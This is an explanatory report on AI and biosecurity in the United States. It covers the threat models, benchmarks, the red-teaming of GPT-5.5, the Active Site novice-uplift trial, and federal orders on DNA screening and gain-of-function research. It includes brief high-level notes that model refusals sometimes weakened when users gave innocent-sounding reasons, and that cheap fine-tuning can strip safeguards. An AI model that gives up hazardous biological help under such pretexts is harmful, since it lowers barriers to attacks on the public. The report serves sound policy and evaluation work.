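# AI and biosecurity in the United States: government policy, defence work and company commitments

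## How AI could change the biological threat, and where it could be stopped

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would use them to do harm, and limiting the damage when that fails. In the United States, federal agencies, research laboratories, companies that manufacture DNA and, more recently, AI developers share this work. AI developers are involved because biology is dual-use, meaning that much of what helps a researcher develop a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon.

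In a podcast from RAND (2026), a policy research institute, the biologist Steph Guerra divided the danger into three parts. AI might give would-be attackers uplift, meaning the ability to do more than they could with only other sources, such as the internet. It might help them get around controls on dangerous materials. And it might make possible weapons that do not exist in nature.

### Models that advise and models that design

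General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on broad collections of data and can attempt almost any task a user types in. Biological AI models, also called biological design tools, are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design molecules. The fear is that an attacker will get advice from general-purpose models and designs from biological models.

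Advice matters because laboratory workers need more than written instructions. They also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists build up over years and seldom write down. A chatbot that searches the literature, reasons through a procedure and suggests why an experiment failed could stand in for some of that experience. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls this lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former policymakers, went further in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, asserting that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. Measuring how much that guidance helps someone in a laboratory would take experiments, and nobody can safely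 test the whole process. Guerra wrote in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers rely on snapshots of single steps because they cannot readily test the risk from end to end.

Among biological models, AlphaFold 3 predicts how biological molecules fit together, while Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, models DNA at the scale of whole genomes. Richard Moulange, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, described Evo 2 as a language model whose language is the string of As, Cs, Gs and Ts that makes up DNA. A tool of this kind offers a candidate sequence, which someone with training must then make and test. It does not explain laboratory work to a beginner. The Belfer Center considers AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest danger, but mostly a more distant one. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think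 tank CSIS, likewise attributes the risk of enhanced or novel pandemic pathogens to future design tools.

In 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that they had used an AI model to design new viruses and had then made them. According to Scientific American, the viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones and harm only the bacterium *E. coli*, and the model's training data left out viruses that could infect plants or animals. These precautions were largely voluntary. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argued that the result is a reason to build defences before the capability is undeniable. The result is decent evidence that AI can produce working viral genomes close to existing ones, but much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people.

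The distinction between AI models that give advice and those that design biological molecules is also becoming less clear. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software on a person's behalf, can operate specialised biological tools for someone who could not operate them alone. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude, a general-purpose model, had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an early step in developing drugs. The company does not make protein design and similar research abilities generally available in its most capable model.

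Experts disagree about how much AI changes the biological threat. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, and so let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for supplies. He rejects both the claim that AI will invent a supervirus able to end civilisation and the claim that it will add nothing to what the best human scientists can do. His example is a small company that used AI to change which tissue a harmless carrier virus could reach, for gene therapy. The most expensive steps were probably manufacturing and animal testing, which the software did not remove. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress,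 similarly cautions that a design is a prediction until someone synthesises and evaluates it, and that many designs may not be viable. Guerra herself told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

### From intention to attack

An attack has roughly five stages: forming the idea, choosing or designing an agent, acquiring the materials and equipment, producing the agent in a usable form, and releasing it. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, separates the physical execution of a project from the thinking and planning that come before it. This distinction is useful for AI because a model can contribute directly to ideas, plans and designs but cannot grow anything itself.

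Guerra describes information as only a small step towards a biological attack, and the later steps have stopped capable people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. The Belfer Center lists laboratories, skilled staff, specialised equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental testing as barriers that hold today, but judges that they are weakening, partly because of insiders and vendors that do not screen customers. AI may also weaken the physical barriers. A chatbot that diagnoses failed experiments is useful in production as well as planning, and the Congressional Research Service points to automated laboratories that run experiments with little or no human involvement.

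A biological weapons project is likely to fail at different points depending on who runs it. A lone individual may have no laboratory, no supplier and no one to ask. An organised group can pool money and skills but has to hide its purchases and its members. A state has institutes, trained staff and legal authority over its own suppliers, and it can describe a weapons programme as defensive research.

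### Which barrier stops whom

The fullest attempt to match barriers to attackers is *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND (2026) published in August with Guerra as lead author. "Defence in depth" means using several imperfect barriers in sequence, so that an attacker who gets past one meets the next. The report covers only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it concentrates on preventing a release. Guerra put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million and deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, were far too small to be included, and a strategy for preventing small attacks might rank the barriers differently.

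The RAND team sorted attackers into six profiles, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). They range from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research comes close to that of the United States. The team found a trade-off between disrupting an attacker, by making the attack impossible to complete, and deterring one, by making it not worth attempting. A group that wants mass death for ideological reasons may not fear punishment, but it needs materials and know-how that others can withhold. A state can usually supply itself, but it has territory, an economy and a government to lose, and it may hold back if it expects investigators to trace the attack or the victims to contain the outbreak before it achieves anything.

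RAND's nine measures fall into four groups:

| Group | Measures | Where they bite |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information and AI tools | Three measures, which include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | People who lack expertise |
| Access to materials | One measure: wider screening of products and customers for the biological precursors of a weapon | People who cannot make or obtain the materials themselves |
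| Detection of misuse | Two measures: real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | All attackers, since detection allows others to interrupt a plot and raises the odds of getting caught |
| Deterrence | Three measures: early warning of outbreaks, attribution and rapid response | States and others who weigh costs against gains |

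Managed access here means releasing a sensitive capability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Attribution means establishing who caused an outbreak.

This scheme relies heavily on detection. A person might put questions to several AI models, request quotes from several DNA companies and buy equipment from several vendors. To each company, the customer would look ordinary or at most slightly odd. The pattern appears only when somebody combines the records, and the summary reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* states that no single entity can provide the central system this requires. Such a system would also need rules about whose records it may hold, which is presumably one reason the summary lists "legal clarification" among the investments to be made.

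CSIS names two critical choke points, AI model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis. Both control access to something an attacker lacks, so by RAND's reasoning they should help most against individuals and poorly supplied groups, and little against a state. That protection is still valuable, because individuals and small groups are the attackers whose numbers AI might increase. But model safeguards cover only the models that have them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can alter it beyond the developer's control.

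The logic of the RAND strategy is plausible, but its effect on safety is hard to estimate. RAND claims that the measures together "could meaningfully lower the risk". This is a judgement about how much they would probably hinder attackers, and there is no record of pandemic-scale attacks to check it against. Several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra responds that a government that waits for undeniable proof will start that work too late.

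### What federal law already covers

Biological weapons are illegal whether or not their makers use AI. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which implements the international treaty against such weapons, makes it a federal crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Attempting or conspiring to do so is also a crime, and the maximum penalty is life in prison. Congress later made it a lesser offence to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

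This ban punishes people who violate it, but it does not set security rules for laboratories or require DNA companies and AI developers to check their customers. The main binding rules for laboratories come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The two agencies list several dozen especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register and accept inspections, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation vets the people who will have access to it.

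The program governs the possession of listed agents, so it can miss a dangerous organism that is not on the list, and it does not cover a design that exists only as a computer file. The Congressional Research Service finds that, beyond the program's penalties, there is "no single, overarching federal law governing biosafety and biosecurity". Oversight instead relies on a mix of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the agent.

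Responsibility is spread just as widely. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) counts fifteen federal agencies with overlapping authority under the National Biodefense Strategy of 2022, and no single body that joins their missions together. The ones that matter most for AI are these:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads the writing of government-wide policy on high-risk biological research.
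- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards, including those for testing DNA suppliers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST, tests AI models for abilities that threaten national security.
- The Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of the CDC, leads the response to pandemics.
- The Department of Homeland Security assesses biological threats and supports the forensic work of tracing an attack.
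- The Department of Energy contributes the scientists and supercomputers of its national laboratories.
- The Defense Department handles the threat from biological weapons.

### Law, money and promises

Three kinds of rules apply to AI and biology, and they differ in whom they bind and what happens to those who break them. Laws such as the weapons ban and the select agent rules apply to everyone within their scope, and violators can face fines or prison, but at the federal level that scope is narrow.

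Conditions on federal money reach further into daily scientific work. The government funds a great deal of biology, and the White House can attach terms to its grants without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. Under the DNA synthesis policy that the White House released on 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. The policy does not directly bind buyers who take no federal money, and a later administration can rewrite it. Its duties fall on suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service observes that they do not necessarily fall on the developers of the AI models that produce the designs.

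Federal policy relies mostly on voluntary promises from those developers. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that describes how it assesses and reduces biological and other severe risks. A company can adopt or revise such a framework far faster than Congress can pass a bill. The Belfer Center objects that these commitments follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure, since a developer that holds back a product may lose customers to one that does not. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments make some of these practices compulsory by requiring frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving a federal agency such broad authority over AI.

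## What tests show about how much AI helps

A law requiring developers to test their models, like the one Anthropic has proposed, would be only as useful as the tests. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers that measure what a model can do by itself. Developers also use red-teaming, in which outside specialists question a model at length before its release to find the limits of its knowledge and what information it will reveal. Neither method measures uplift. That requires a controlled trial in which some people have AI and others do not. Few such trials exist, so policymakers mostly have to infer uplift from evidence about models alone.

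### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a prominent benchmark in this field, is the flagship test of SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, especially working out why an experiment has gone wrong, and many include laboratory images. They include methods that could be used for either research or misuse but leave out overtly hazardous material. According to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, the designers looked for questions that matter to competent laboratory work and require specialist knowledge, and experts reviewed the answers.

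Expert virologists who took the test with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions within their own specialities. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored only about five points lower than o3. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

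In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the VCT, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have beaten all the experts. A revised VCT followed in July. It has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, and experts averaged 21.1 per cent on the text-only part, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

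These scores do not measure laboratory competence. Working virologists get about four in five questions wrong, which mostly shows that the questions are narrow and hard. The best model still missed nearly half. More importantly, an expert wrote each question in technical language, with the relevant details already picked out. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense, and the VCT tests none of these skills.

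Refusals also make raw scores harder to interpret, because a model can score low by refusing questions it could have answered. On another SecureBio test, about pathogens of especially high concern, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. SecureBio therefore also reports scores that exclude refused questions.

According to OpenAI, existing benchmarks may also miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results, because they rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. (In a wet lab, people handle biological samples rather than work on a computer.)

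Still, the scores show that a chatbot can now provide much of the troubleshooting knowledge once confined to specialists, at least to someone who can ask for it properly. SecureBio, which now publishes all its results on a dashboard, reports that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines and continue to improve. But once every leading model beats every expert, comparing models with experts can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable.

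### Specialists questioning a model

Red-teaming is closer to real use because the questioner can follow up on an answer. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biological content. In one exchange, the scientists gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study not yet published.

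On sensitive subjects, the model usually gave general concepts without practical detail, although its refusals sometimes weakened when the user gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking. SecureBio concluded that this pattern probably limits what a novice would gain. An experienced scientist might gain more, because high-level advice about where a project will get stuck is useful to someone who knows how to do the work.

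The scientists made an informed judgement about uplift but did not measure it. They had no comparison group and did not systematically try to break the safeguards. They were also far better than a beginner at asking questions and spotting errors. Red-teaming can show that a model is able to give a certain kind of help, but not how many people would succeed because of it.

### The Active Site trial

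The largest public laboratory trial of AI uplift took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks with 153 novices, as described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

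The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, the model that had beaten most virologists on the VCT. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety instruction but no scientific guidance. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

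Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in question was a harmless one that cannot replicate on its own. Before the trial, the team had registered its main measure, which was how many people completed all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

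| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was only one person. One more success would have raised the AI group's rate to 6.5 per cent, almost the same as the other group's, and two more would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

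Dividing the AI group's completion rate by the internet group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. That range extends from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

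Suppose, for example, that AI doubles a novice's chance of finishing, from 4 per cent to 8 per cent. In groups of this size, about three people would succeed on average without AI and about six with it. The group without AI would still come out ahead by chance in roughly one trial in ten. A result of four against five would also be unsurprising if AI made no difference.

Completion rates were lower than the team had expected. It had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of people would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against the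 very large effect the team had assumed, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

### Signs of a smaller effect

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86 per cent. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval that again included 1, meaning no effect.

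This analysis was post hoc, meaning that the team had not committed to it before the trial. Such analyses deserve less weight because researchers who choose a method afterwards may end up with one that happens to produce an interesting answer. The alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if this task is considered alone. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. Someone with more than eight weeks might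 turn this partial progress into a success.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier use of AI did not predict success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

The trial resembled a real attack only loosely. Participants had an easier job in some ways, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than they would be in practice. Their job was harder in other ways, because they could not study at home or ask a knowledgeable friend, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

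### What went wrong in the conversations

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It suggests that the models were partly responsible for the low success rates, which for several months had seemed to result from participants' poor manual skill. The paper concentrates on a part of the DNA assembly task that requires no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way of joining them.

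Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original trial recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right. When the researchers checked the notebooks for what people had used in their final attempt, only 33 had chosen a correct combination, and 29 of those had also chosen a method that would work. Since 12 people completed the task, fewer had failed at the bench than the original count suggested.

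This changes where people appear to have failed. The 12 successes mean that about 21 per cent managed the hands-on work if 56 people were in a position to succeed, but 41 per cent if only 29 were. The models had frequently given wrong advice, which a novice had little way of recognising. The original paper also reported that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

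The 41 per cent figure probably overstates how well the other participants would have done with the right materials. Those who had the right materials may have been more careful or more able, and the rest might have failed at the bench anyway. The analysis also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it means one can't assume that a novice who failed with a chatbot did so for lack of manual skill.

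Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This is perhaps the best available reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but nobody has yet shown how many more novices would succeed with the better advice.

### Newer models and trained users

The direct way to find out would be to repeat the trial, but as of mid-November 2026 no one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The explanation is partly money and partly time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior researchers, estimated that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The trial also took the full attention of a four-person team for more than a year, during which the leading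 developers replaced their models several times.

Studies on computers are quicker and have found larger effects. Scale Labs, the research arm of the company Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and university researchers to give novices biosecurity-related tasks that required no laboratory. Novices with AI consistently outperformed those with only internet search, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. The study reported a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but the critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (Dividing those rounded figures gives a ratio of only 3.4.) The study is good evidence that beginners can get useful knowledge from a model, which the VCT cannot show, but it did not test whether they could then use that knowledge in a laboratory.

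There is even less evidence about trained users. The earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues found were short or had ten participants or fewer. They also cite demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of professional researchers, and suggest that expertise may explain why their own trial differed, since an expert can ask a precise question and discard a bad answer. If they are right, AI could help a biology graduate student more than a beginner, even though the beginner has more to learn. The best-controlled evidence so far is about beginners, but Active Site has proposed extending its method to people with doctoral-level training.

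### Is laboratory skill the barrier?

People who think that benchmarks exaggerate the danger usually point to tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been in print for decades and that finding them was never the hard part. Biologists learn by watching a mentor and failing repeatedly, much as surgeons and plumbers do. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts just to move a small amount of liquid accurately. She reasons that if execution is the obstacle, AI's contribution is limited for now.

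SecureBio's scientists think this groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students compete each year to engineer biological systems. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so relying on inexperience as protection is unwise.

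The Active Site results don't fully fit either side's view. About four-fifths of the novices, with or without AI, learned to measure liquids to the trial's standard, and more than half of those without AI kept human cells alive through the required stages. Both results are better than Olvera's account would suggest. Yet fewer than one in five completed DNA assembly or virus production, and only nine people out of 153 completed the core sequence, despite having a supplied laboratory and 156 hours to use it. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine in a project where every step has to work.

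Participants in the trial had o3, a model that outscored 94 per cent of virologists, but it did not noticeably raise the number of novices who finished. This supports sceptics, because it is direct evidence that expert-level answers do not give beginners expert-level results. It is also a reason for caution about treating the further rise in VCT scores, from 44 to 52 per cent, as a measure of growing danger.

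The transcripts support the argument that the trial understates the danger. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, better advice should prevent some of them, and models improve much faster than people's manual skills do. The argument is strongest for choosing and planning, where the transcript analysis found the errors. It is weaker for virus production, where few people succeeded and no one has published a comparable breakdown of the reasons.

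On present evidence, it seems reasonable to believe that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage at most and that current models give them more, but how much more is close to a guess. Even a good estimate of uplift would not be enough to estimate the number of attacks, which also depends on how many people would try. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's predictions, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right about models the trial did not include.

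## White House orders and the limits on dangerous research

Since 2023, the White House has dealt with AI and biology mainly through executive orders, without waiting for a reliable estimate of uplift. In an executive order, a president tells federal agencies how to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. The next president can revoke the order.

### The 2023 order on AI

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order counted a powerful model as risky if it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a biological weapon, even if the model had been trained to refuse dangerous requests. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can often remove such safeguards.

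President Biden's executive order on AI gave most of its work on biology to federal agencies. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, the Department of Homeland Security had to tell the president which types of AI model posed the greatest chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and recommend how to oversee them. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Developers of the largest models had to report on their training and safety tests, and the computing threshold for reporting was lower for biological AI models. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders.

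Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the developers' reporting duty. The DNA condition lasted longer because Trump renewed it in his own order. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for researchers, shows that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, is keeping its earlier DNA requirements until a new policy takes full effect.

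### The 2025 order on laboratories

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which concerns experiments more than AI models. It deals mainly with dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Trump argued that such work could cause widespread deaths and that the Biden administration had supervised it too loosely. The subject had become far more contentious during the COVID-19 pandemic because some people suspect that scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to an animal origin.

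Federal funding for this research was to end immediately in countries with inadequate oversight and in "countries of concern". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gives China and Iran as examples of countries of concern. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend the research until OSTP wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump also wanted a strategy to govern, limit and track certain research that received no federal money, according to *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

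Within two days, NIH stopped considering new grants that met the order's definition, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). In June, under NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), the agency ended support for existing projects of this kind in the foreign countries covered by the order and suspended the rest. Scientists had less than two weeks to report any work that NIH had not already identified, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

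Trump wanted to replace a 2024 policy that had barely taken effect. The Biden White House had written it to combine separate rules on dual-use research and on pathogens that scientists might make more capable of causing a pandemic. Universities had to sort the relevant projects into two categories and send them for review. COGR, an association of research universities, noted that the policy would also cover some work with small amounts of toxins that earlier rules had exempted.

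The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed his order to replace it, so laboratories had no experience of it. Reason reported that the administration had already suspended the policy in January. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes the January instruction more cautiously, as telling agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect.

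### Three tasks in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which sets tasks for federal agencies but does not by itself bind anyone outside government. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists three tasks under the plan's biosecurity heading:

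| Task | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce the rule | The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, and NIH's purchasing deadlines fall in July and October 2027 |
| Bring government and industry together to create a way for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers | No agency appears to have announced one |
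| Build and update tests of AI models for national security risks, through CAISI, security agencies and research institutions | Continuing work with no end date |

Of these tasks, data sharing relates most closely to RAND's concern about scattered records, because a buyer could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Hopkins suggested that NIST appoint a third party to collect reports in a database that the suppliers could not search, which would protect their customers' privacy. She expected Congress would have to pay for it.

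Other parts of the plan could add to the risk if agencies carry them out carelessly. The plan proposes exploring whether to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal land, partly to train biological AI models. Hopkins recommended excluding potential pandemic pathogens or keeping the sensitive data secure. She also worried about new datasets on how pathogens spread or evade immunity, because a model trained on them might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

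Trump signed another AI order, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes provisions for giving the government access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before their release to selected partners. The Congressional Research Service finds that the order is mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The detailed rules on biology came the following month, in the policy that the 2025 order had required from OSTP.

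### What federal money may no longer buy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline in Trump's order. It replaces the 2024 policy along with rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It leaves export controls and the Federal Select Agent Program unchanged.

The policy has two broad categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and international research of concern. Research falls into the first if it meets both parts of a test. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these seven outcomes:

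- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent or the protection that a vaccine provides;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
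- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include the loss of trade in an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. The new definition covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, so it can include a newly designed organism that is on no list. Scientists and officials now have to predict what an experiment might do, which is harder than checking a name against a list.

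The funding rules are as follows:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Agencies may not fund it |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes | Agencies may fund it after a review panel checks that it does not meet the full definition |
| International: research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Agencies may not fund it |
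| International: other research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Agencies may fund it only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to control it |

The ban on work in countries of concern covers all life-science research, not just work on pathogens, so a heart disease study in one of these countries would also lose federal support. The policy does not name the countries, institutions or individuals. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries had until 17 November 2026 to draw up a list, which they were to publish only "as appropriate".

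### How a proposal gets through

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application. If there is a possible concern, the scientist also prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional committee of at least five life-science experts.

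If a federal agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the experiments from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. One panel for all federal agencies reviews both, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. Projects needed for a public health or agricultural emergency, or critical to national security, can get an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days.

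After the award, the committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and inform the institution and funding agency within 24 hours.

The main weakness of this process is that it relies on scientists to identify their own work as risky. Funding agencies review the declarations, and the panel may audit up to 25 per cent of those that report no concern, but the policy sets no minimum. The policy relies instead on heavy penalties. An institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Grant terms also tie compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain federal money through false statements.

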